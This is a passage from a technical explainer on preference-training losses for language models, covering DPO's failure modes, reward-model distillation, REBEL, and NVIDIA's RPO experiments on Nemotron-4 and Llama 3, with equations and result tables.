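Under these assumptions, each pair's implicit gap $h$ can vary independently, so the total loss approaches its minimum of zero only as every gap goes to infinity. Because the reference probabilities in the gap are fixed and positive, an infinite gap means that the loser's probability has fallen to zero while the winner's is still positive. The loss can therefore approach zero even if the winner's probability is tiny and the rest goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

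Suppose the training pairs are A-B and C-D, with A and C preferred, and the model can also write a gibberish response, E. A policy that gives A and C 0.1% probability each, B and D none, and E the remaining 99.8% has a DPO loss of zero. A policy that splits all the probability between A and C has the same loss. Raising beta changes how quickly training approaches these policies, but not which policies minimise the loss.

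This result describes what the loss permits, but training may never get there, because real models share parameters between responses and developers stop training early. To study where gradient descent leads, Fisch and colleagues analysed a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a single score and ignores word order. When this model is trained on a single preference pair, each DPO step changes a word's score in proportion to the word's count in the preferred response minus its count in the rejected one.

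For example, suppose the winner is "the film was good", the loser is "the film was bad", and the vocabulary is just those five words, all equally likely at first. Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves the other three scores unchanged.

| Change in the two scores | Probability of "the film was good" | Probability of "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|
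| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.007% | 57% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit gap in the last row is only 0.6, so DPO's gradient weight is still about 70% of its initial value.

The general proof shows only that an upper bound on the winner's probability falls at every step. The probability itself can rise for a while, as it does in the second row. A further result is that the response made up entirely of the most favoured word keeps pulling further ahead of the winner, and does so fastest when the two responses in the pair are similar.

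Language models don't satisfy the bag-of-words assumption, but several groups had already observed preferred responses becoming less probable during DPO training, an effect called likelihood displacement. It isn't always harmful. In the four-response example from the first section, the policy with the best trade-off between score and KL divergence gives C a probability of 10.7%, down from 25%, even though C is preferred to D. The probability has moved to A and B, which are better. Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to bad responses instead, and the DPO loss doesn't directly prevent that.

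### Fitting the implicit gap to the score gap

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the score gap equals the implicit gap for any two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are available, a natural way to look for that optimum is to penalise the difference between the two gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

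Fisch and colleagues call this reward model distillation, because one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They note that Mao and colleagues independently derived the same loss. The loss needs no preference labels, and swapping the two responses leaves it unchanged. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy.

Training now has a finite target for each pair, 0.2 for A-B and 3.0 for A-D, and pulls the implicit gap back if it overshoots. MMPO with $k = 1$ has the same targets but weights the pairs differently. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to $h$ is $2(h - g)$, where $g$ is the score gap, so at the start A-D has 15 times as much influence as A-B. Under MMPO it has about 9 times as much. The difference widens for larger gaps, because the squared loss's initial gradient grows in proportion to the gap while MMPO's never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. As a result,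 one wildly wrong score can dominate a batch under the squared loss.

The targets are also consistent with one another. A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 1.3, so the target for A-C is 1.5. IPO uses the same target for every pair, so its targets conflict when pairs overlap. Fisch and colleagues show that after IPO is trained on "first beats second" and "second beats third", adding "first beats third" shrinks the total spread between the responses by a third, even though the new label confirms the ranking.

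### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem about distillation is that any policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective, which is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the reference policy can produce every possible response, that every pair of responses to every prompt has some chance of appearing in the training data, and that all scores are finite.

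The optimal policy for the RLHF objective has a distillation loss of zero on every pair, so any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair. For a given prompt, the log-probabilities of the two policies must then differ by the same amount for every response. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so that amount is zero and the policies are identical. The argument works for any scores, including scores that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

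The assumption about the data is much less realistic. A real dataset contains only a handful of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. Suppose it contains only the pair A-D, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy gives A and D equal probabilities, the loss is zero whenever A is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as D. The optimal policy meets this condition, with 47.8% for A and 2.4% for D. So does a policy that gives 0.2% to A, 0.01% to D and nearly all the rest to the gibberish response E.

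Distillation removes the infinite gap but still allows the winner's probability to collapse, as long as the loser's falls with it. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation avoids DPO's degenerate solution for a single pair, but they hold the winner's probability fixed and solve for the loser's, so the proof doesn't cover this case. In practice, something else has to prevent the collapse, such as the model's shared parameters, early stopping or an extra term in the loss.

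### Sensitivity to the reward scale

The policy matches a score gap of $g$ when the log-probability ratios of the two responses differ by $g/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required difference is 2 for A-B and 30 for A-D. Relative to the reference policy, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of about 7, and the odds of A against D by a factor of about 10 trillion.

A difference of 30 requires only a moderate change per token, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). If D is 100 tokens long, making each token 26% less probable is enough. The resulting policy will practically never write D. The same would hold if the true score gap were 1.0, since the odds would still rise by a factor of 22,000. Errors in large gaps therefore change the policy's behaviour very little, while an error in A-B could reverse which of two common responses the policy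 is more likely to write. Even so, the squared loss mainly trains the policy to fit the large gaps.

The target depends only on the ratio between the scores and beta, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect DPO, because the labels stay the same. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have a natural unit, but other scorers don't, and developers who switch scorers have to tune beta again. Fisch and colleagues searched values of beta from 0.01 to 100 and found the best value depended on the bias in the preference data.

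### Using several reward models

To reduce the risk of copying one reward model's mistakes, Fisch and colleagues propose training against a set of plausible reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and maximising the improvement over the reference policy according to the least favourable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{i}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r_i(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, r_i(x,y)\Big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

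Researchers call this approach pessimism. Subtracting the reference policy's average score under each reward model removes that model's arbitrary offset. A small set of reward models may not include an accurate one. But if the set is too varied, almost any change to the policy scores badly under at least one model, so the policy stays close to the reference.

For training, they turn this objective into a variant of the distillation loss:

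$$\min_i\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

In each batch, the policy fits whichever reward model it already matches best. The second term, a KL divergence with strength $\gamma$, keeps the policy near the reference policy. It runs in the opposite direction from the KL divergence in RLHF, so it averages over the reference policy's responses.

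The justification for the loss is a theorem that the best pessimistic policy is the one closest to the reference among the optimal policies for the individual reward models. The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires a convex set of reward models, meaning one that includes every weighted average of its members. The theorem can fail for a finite set, so the loss is then a heuristic. Suppose one reward model scores A 3 points above D, the other scores D 3 points above A, and the reference policy gives each 50%. The best pessimistic policy is the reference itself, because any shift lowers the expected score under one of the models. If the theorem held here, the best pessimistic policy would strongly favour A or D.

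The theory is sounder for a single reward model. The KL term then amounts to pessimism over all reward models whose score gaps are close enough to the original model's in mean squared error, and this set is convex.

The KL term also helps with the coverage problem. It grows large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference often generates, so it penalises moving all the probability to E. Fisch and colleagues found that it reduced the fall in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, even though they computed it on fresh samples from the reference rather than on the training pairs. Adding the same term to ordinary DPO also produces a finite target, but the target is the same for every pair, as in IPO.

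### A test with biased preference data

To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues gave the training data a misleading correlation between length and quality. They used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences, relabelled every pair with it, and treated its scores as the truth. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set.

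They trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set with DPO, IPO and four new variants:

- distilled DPO, which uses the squared loss with one reward model
- pessimistic DPO, which adds the KL term to ordinary DPO
- pessimistic distilled DPO, which combines the squared loss and the KL term
- ensemble DPO, which also uses the KL term but has five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

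When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, all three variants with distillation scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When it was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model scored highest, again significantly above DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the squared loss rather than the KL term.

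Distillation probably beat DPO because its targets were finite. It had no extra labels, since the single reward model was trained on the same 30,000 pairs as the policy. The ensemble's success is less general, because the researchers knew that length was the problem and built the training subsets so that the reward models would differ in their preference for it. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy tended to match reward models trained on data favouring long ones. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no gain. Developers who don't know what is wrong with their data can't easily build the kind of ensemble that helped.

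The advantage mostly disappeared without an artificial bias. Fisch and colleagues report no significant gain on TL;DR when the longer summary was preferred 60% of the time, the setting closest to the natural rate. They also trained models on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
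| Distilled DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble DPO against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distilled DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Distilled DPO tied exactly with DPO in the direct comparison. These results support distillation as protection against biased preference data, but they give little reason to expect better responses when the data is good.

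### REBEL repeats the regression on fresh samples

Distillation uses a fixed dataset, so the policy learns nothing about responses that it starts to write during training. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, addressed this by applying the same regression repeatedly to new samples. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to each prompt in a batch from the current policy, $\pi_t$.
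2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Train the policy to minimise the loss below, and use the result as $\pi_{t+1}$.

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\right)^{2}$$

This is the distillation loss with $1/\eta$ in place of beta and the latest policy in place of the fixed reference. The second response can also come from another source, such as an existing dataset.

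The effect of moving the reference accumulates over rounds. If every regression were exact, each round would multiply each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. In the running example with $\eta = 1$, A's probability rises from 25% to 47.8% after one round, 58% after two and 88% after ten. Ten rounds give the same policy as a single exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$. The pull towards the original model weakens with every round, which increases the risk of over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

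To limit this in the summarisation experiments, Gao and colleagues subtracted from each score a penalty of 0.05 times the log-ratio of the current policy's probability to the original model's. If the regressions were exact, the policy would then converge to the solution of the ordinary RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.05$.

### A guarantee that allows for regression errors

The theorem about distillation needs a perfect fit on every possible pair. Gao and colleagues assume only that the mean squared error of each regression is at most $\epsilon$ on the kind of pairs that REBEL samples. They prove that at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds then scores nearly as well as any comparison policy $\pi^*$, with a shortfall of at most

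$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\,\epsilon}\right), \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the second response. The first term shrinks with more rounds. The second depends on how well the regressions fit and on $C$, which measures how well the sampled responses cover those of the comparison policy. If $\mu$ gives A, B, C and D 25% each and the comparison policy always writes A, this coefficient is 4. If the comparison policy writes some response a million times as often as $\mu$ does, the coefficient is at least a million, and the guarantee is useless unless the regression error is extremely small.

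This is a more realistic guarantee than the one for distillation, because the data only has to cover the policies developers want to compete with. The proof also relies on one response in each pair coming from the current policy, which keeps the regression accurate on the responses the policy now writes. But the theorem defines success by the reward model's scores, so it doesn't guarantee good responses if those scores are wrong.

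### Relation to policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement-learning approach in RLHF, sample responses and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline. At the start of a REBEL round, the policy equals $\pi_t$ and both log-ratios are zero, so the first training step raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$ in proportion to the score gap. Each response's score acts as the baseline for the other, which reduces the noise in the gradient. RLOO, a version of the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, that uses this kind of baseline, takes almost the same step when it has two samples. REBEL differs in the later steps of the round because its updates shrink as the implicit gap approaches its target.

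Gao and colleagues also relate REBEL to the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. When they approximate the log-ratios as linear functions of the parameters and solve the resulting least-squares problem exactly, the solution is a natural policy-gradient step. Computing that step directly means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. REBEL instead uses ordinary gradient descent on the regression loss.

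The usual practical substitute is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which ignores changes to a response's probability beyond a fixed limit. PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards, so developers must keep four large models in memory. REBEL does not need this second network.

### How well REBEL works

The main experiment used Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR, with a reward model as large as the policy. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

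| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not tested |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline here. Like REBEL, it samples fresh responses from the latest policy and scores them with the same reward model, but its loss uses only which response scored higher. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points is therefore good evidence that the size of the score gap is useful. Part of the lead may reflect the settings, since REBEL also moved somewhat further from the starting model. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller, and at 6.9 billion parameters it is well within the margin of error. The PPO figure at that size also comes from another group's experiments. REBEL ran faster than PPO and used less memory.

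In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. They trained DPO and the first round of REBEL on the same pairs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the loss function.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
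|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, one round | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, two rounds | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, three rounds | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 |

One round of REBEL beat DPO by 3.4 points on the length-controlled measure and by half a point or less on the other two. Further rounds improved the AlpacaEval results but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 4 points. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Over-optimisation of the reward model is another possibility, especially since they omitted the penalty for moving away from the original model in this experiment.

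The settings also show how much the reward scale matters. With the Starling reward model, $\eta$ was 1 (equivalent to a beta of 1), but with ArmoRM it was a million in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. At a million, a score gap of 0.01 gives a target log-ratio difference of 10,000, far more than any sensible training run would reach. The target therefore hardly restrained the policy, and the loss mostly pushed each pair apart in proportion to its score gap until training ended. The first-round comparison with DPO is better evidence for weighting pairs by their score gaps than for fitting the gaps exactly.

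### Guarding against a faulty reward model

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) constructed an example of how limited data misleads preference training. It has three responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset covers the best response well but contains only one comparison involving a bad response, and the bad response wins it by chance. They proved that, with a probability of about 10%, DPO and IPO then learn a policy whose expected reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable. This holds for any beta and can happen even when the policy stays close to the reference. A reward model trained on the same labels could make the same mistake, and distillation would pass it on to the policy.

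Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, maximises reward under the least favourable reward model that still fits the labels. The final loss compares length-normalised log-probabilities, includes a term that raises the winner's probability, and gradually adjusts the labels so that rarely compared pairs have less effect. On four combinations of Llama-3-8B models and datasets, it beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure. Adding only a term that raises the winner's probability to the DPO loss gave worse results than DPO in three of the four cases, so preventing likelihood displacement does not seem to be enough. They did not compare POWER-DL with distillation or REBEL.

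Another option is to make the reward model itself more cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled 64 responses to a prompt, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a typical response. The reward model also had to keep fitting the human preferences. They then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how often a judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

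| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse that occurs without a KL penalty, but the best result was hardly better than ordinary PPO's. Distillation can't drop the penalty, because the implicit reward is defined using beta. Using both safeguards together gave a lower result, which suggests that feeding pessimistic scores into the distillation loss could make the policy too cautious, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

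Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, subtract an amount from each response's estimated reward that depends on how uncertain that estimate is. They estimate the uncertainty from how often, and against which alternatives, the data compares each response. For example, if response A scored 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.0 because it had very few comparisons, and response B scored 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, the adjusted scores would be 1.0 and 1.7, and training would favour B. In a simulated grid world, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. The evidence for language models is much weaker. On a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, a simplified version left accuracy at picking preferred responses unchanged at 58%.

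## NVIDIA's RPO: matching score gaps, and a controlled comparison of losses

NVIDIA used a reward model to score most of the preference pairs for training Nemotron-4 340B, an open language model released in June 2024. DPO used only the order of those scores, which the developers thought caused some of the problems they saw. Partway through training, they switched to a new loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Like distillation, RPO fits the implicit gap to the score gap, but it measures the mismatch differently.

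The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses, even when the chosen one was good. Long training also tended to improve one benchmark at the expense of others. The report notes that some rejected responses were far worse than the chosen ones, while others were nearly as good. DPO keeps widening the implicit gap in both cases, which according to the report leads to "unlearning" good responses. In the running example, training on the pair A-B makes B ever less probable relative to A, although A scored only 0.2 higher (2.0 against 1.8).

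The reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples to predict five ratings, including helpfulness and verbosity. A weighted sum combines these into one score. The developers found that models that predict ratings capture small differences between similar responses better than models trained on comparisons. This is useful for a loss that depends on the size of the score gap.

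### The RPO loss

Write $h$ for the implicit gap, $g$ for the score gap and $\eta$ for a constant that rescales the scores. RPO turns both gaps into probabilities with the logistic function and penalises the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = p \log \frac{p}{\sigma(h)} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-\sigma(h)}, \qquad p = \sigma(\eta g)$$

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $\sigma(h)$. It is zero when $h = \eta g$.

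The terms of the loss that contain only $p$ don't depend on the policy. Without them, RPO is the MMPO loss from the section on margins, with $\eta$ in place of $k$, so the two methods have the same gradient. With $\eta = 1$, training pushes A and B apart only weakly and stops once their implicit gap reaches 0.2, so B avoids most of the unlearning. *MaPPO* (2025) addresses the same problem by using the score gap to adjust how much the rejected response contributes to the loss.

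Like distillation, RPO still allows both responses to become less probable together. The Nemotron-4 developers had already added a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and they kept a small version of it in RPO.

### How NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4

Preference training began with one pass of DPO over 160,000 pairs. For prompts without a checkable answer, the developers kept only pairs whose chosen response had a high score. Three rounds of RPO followed, with 300,000 pairs and a looser filter. Each round started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference policy. The developers fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tuned $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1.

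| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (obeying precise instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

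The first round of RPO improved every benchmark in the table. It raised IFEval by 16.5 points, after DPO had raised it by 0.3. Later rounds were more mixed, as HumanEval dipped in the second and MT-Bench in the third.

It's hard to know how much of this improvement came from the loss. The RPO rounds used nearly twice as many pairs as the DPO stage, different filtering and a reference policy that changed each round. The developers report no DPO run under the same conditions. The 16.5-point gain in following instructions such as "answer in three paragraphs" looks more like an effect of the data than of the loss's gentler treatment of pairs with similar scores.

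### A family of losses

In February 2025, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA turned RPO into a general framework and used it to run the comparison that was missing. (The first author, Shengyang Sun, is not the Sun who led the work on γ-PO.) Their paper, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, defines RPO as any loss that measures a distance between the implicit gap $h$ and a target, $\eta g$. The two main distances they consider are half the squared difference and the KL divergence above, which they call the backward KL. Under this definition, several existing methods differ only in their distance and target.

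| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | Backward KL | The same constant for every pair |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | Backward KL | $\eta$ times the score gap |
| IPO | Squared | 0.5 for every pair |
| Reward-model distillation | Squared | $\eta$ times the score gap |

The loss reduces to DPO's when the score gap is infinite, because then $p = 1$ and the only term left is $-\log \sigma(h)$. Conservative DPO assumes that each label has the same fixed chance of being right. If that chance is 90%, the target gap is 2.2, where the logistic function equals 0.9. BRAIn, another method from 2024, has the same loss as Nemotron-4's RPO when beta and $\eta$ are both 1.

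ODPO also fits the RPO framework, although Sun and colleagues don't list it. If the offset is proportional to the score gap, ODPO equals DPO with a reference policy that already favours high-scoring responses. The claim that RPO recovers SimPO is less convincing, even if we ignore SimPO's margin, because SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, while a reference policy can only subtract a term from it.

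When both gaps are small, the two distances are nearly the same up to a factor of four. They diverge at larger gaps because the logistic function flattens out. Near the target, an error in A-D's implicit gap adds about a fifth as much to the backward KL loss as an equal error in A-B's, whereas the squared distance penalises both errors equally. The backward KL seems more sensible, since errors in small gaps have more effect on what the policy writes.

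### Several responses and online training

Extending the squared distance to $K$ responses brings back the normalising constant. Sun and colleagues remove it by subtracting from each implicit reward and each score the average of the others. With $a_k$ for the implicit reward of response $k$ and $b_k$ for $\eta$ times its score, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\big(a_k - \bar a_{-k}\big) - \big(b_k - \bar b_{-k}\big)\Big]^2$$

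where $\bar a_{-k}$ and $\bar b_{-k}$ are the averages over the other $K-1$ responses. In the running example, B, C and D average 0.43, so A's score of 2.0 becomes 1.57. Anything that all the responses share cancels. With two responses, this is the distillation loss.

For the backward KL, the softmax replaces the logistic function. It exponentiates the numbers and divides each result by their total. With $\eta = 1$, it turns the scores of A to D into the optimal policy's percentages from the first section, from 47.8% for A down to 2.4% for D. Training fits the softmax of the implicit rewards to these percentages, as InfoNCA does.

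Both losses can also run online, with the policy writing $K$ new responses to each prompt at every step. For the squared distance, the resulting update is already familiar from reinforcement learning. Define an adjusted score for each response:

$$u_k = \eta\, r(x,y_k) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

Differentiating the loss shows that each step pushes $\log \pi(y_k \mid x)$ up or down in proportion to $u_k$ minus the average adjusted score of the other responses. This is the RLOO policy-gradient algorithm, with its penalty for departing from the reference policy included in the reward. Regression on score gaps is therefore equivalent to RLOO when every update uses new responses, but not when training reuses old ones, as distillation does.

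With the backward KL, each response's weight in the update is instead the difference between its two softmax probabilities, so no weight can exceed 1, however extreme a score is. Sun and colleagues compare this update to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that divides scores by their standard deviation within a group of responses.

### A reward model as the true judge

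Researchers usually train on one source of preferences and test on a benchmark with another judge, which makes it hard to tell whether a loss did its job. Sun and colleagues instead asked how well each loss satisfies the judge that labelled the data. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

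1. Fine-tune the base versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. These are the starting models.
2. Take 120,000 other prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Sample several responses to each from the starting model, score them with the judge, and pair the best with a random one.
3. Train with each loss, and keep the settings and checkpoint that the judge scores highest on 1,024 validation prompts.
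4. Use the judge to compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's, on 1,024 new LMSYS prompts and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval.

A trial run supported this choice of metric. During training, the judge's average score and the win rate rose clearly, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a clear trend. In the same trial, training on LMSYS prompts gave a higher win rate on the LMSYS test than training on synthetic prompts (70.5% against 67.3%), but did slightly worse on AlpacaEval (71.6% against 73.3%).

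The main results are percentage win rates against the starting model. KTO trains a model on individual responses marked as good or bad.

| Training method | Responses per prompt | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Offline SimPO | 2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Offline KTO | 2 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
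| Offline RPO, backward KL | 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Offline RPO, backward KL | 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Offline RPO, squared | 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Offline RPO, squared | 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| Online RPO, backward KL, true judge | 4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Online RPO, squared (RLOO), true judge | 4 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Online RPO, backward KL, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
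| Online RPO, squared (RLOO), learned reward model | 4 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

The 8B figures are averages over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of at most ±2 points for every method except KTO. Each 70B figure comes from a single run, so small differences there mean little.

### Offline RPO did no better than DPO

With two responses per prompt, DPO and the backward-KL version of RPO are within the margin of error of each other at 8B. At 70B, DPO is ahead by 3 points on LMSYS prompts and by 1.3 on AlpacaEval. Using the exact score gap brought no measurable benefit, even though the gap came from a judge that is correct by definition.

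The two losses may have tied because tuning made them nearly the same. Sun and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 1 to 100. DPO raised the 8B model's average score only from 5.28 to 5.50, so the gaps within pairs were probably a few tenths of a point. A gap of 0.2 gives $p = 55\%$ when $\eta$ is 1, 88% when it is 10, and practically 100% when it is 100, which makes RPO effectively DPO. If high values worked best, the tie shows that RPO's extra flexibility wasn't useful here, but we can't conclude much from it about RPO with soft targets.

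The choice of pairs also favours DPO. RPO is supposed to help when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. Pairing the best response with a random one produces fewer of these close pairs than pairing two random responses. The judge also never mislabels a pair.

The squared loss did much worse than DPO, by 7 points at 8B and almost 10 at 70B on the LMSYS prompts. The same loss tied with DPO in the helpfulness experiment by Fisch and colleagues, and beat it in the first round of REBEL, where the target was too distant to restrain the policy. Sun and colleagues searched beta values from 0.003 to 0.1 for the squared loss, so their targets may have restrained the policy. The evaluation doesn't reward a policy for stopping at the right gap, because a higher judge score always counts as better.

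With the backward KL, going from two responses to four changed the LMSYS win rate by +1.1 points at 8B and -1.6 at 70B. With the squared distance, the changes were -3.2 and +4.0 points. On AlpacaEval, no change exceeded 1 point. Sun and colleagues conclude that the number of responses made no significant difference. But the two-response data already benefited from the extra samples, since the judge had picked the best of several as the winner. The experiment also does not show how a joint loss over four responses compares with training on the six separate pairs they form.

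### Online training and the quality of the reward model

Sampling fresh responses helped far more than changing the offline loss. With the backward KL and four responses, online training raised the LMSYS win rate from 70.2% to 78.6% at 8B and from 77.1% to 85.7% at 70B. At 70B, online training took at most 250 steps of 64 prompts, about 13% of the prompts used in offline training.

The backward KL also beat RLOO in online training. Its lead on LMSYS was under 1 point at 8B but 7 points at 70B. At 70B, the backward-KL policy drifted from the reference more slowly while its score rose faster. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through, whereas every backward-KL run was stable, so the 70B lead may come more from stability than from better use of the scores.

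Repeating offline training recovered most of the advantage of online training. In each new round, Sun and colleagues sampled responses from the latest policy and used that policy as the reference.

| LMSYS win rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline DPO | 68.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| 70B, offline RPO, backward KL | 75.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| 70B, online RPO, backward KL | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

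After three rounds, offline and online RPO are level on LMSYS prompts, and online RPO is 1.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval. DPO gained about as much from the repeated rounds as offline RPO did. This makes it more likely that some of Nemotron-4's improvement over three rounds came from continued training with a new reference model each time, and would have occurred with DPO too.

All of these online results rely on direct access to the true judge, which developers working from human preferences don't have. To simulate this, Sun and colleagues trained new reward models on the judge's preference pairs, starting from the same 8B and 70B models as the policies, and ran online training against them. The 8B win rate fell from 78.6% to 57.3%. The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell, a clear case of over-optimisation. Offline DPO reached 70.5% on the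 same preference pairs without a reward model, so online training against this learned model did worse than using none.

The result isn't evidence against learned reward models in general, because Sun and colleagues used a simple recipe and left better recipes to future work. Their reward models were also trained only on responses from the starting model, so they probably became less reliable as the policy moved away from it.

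### What the design can show

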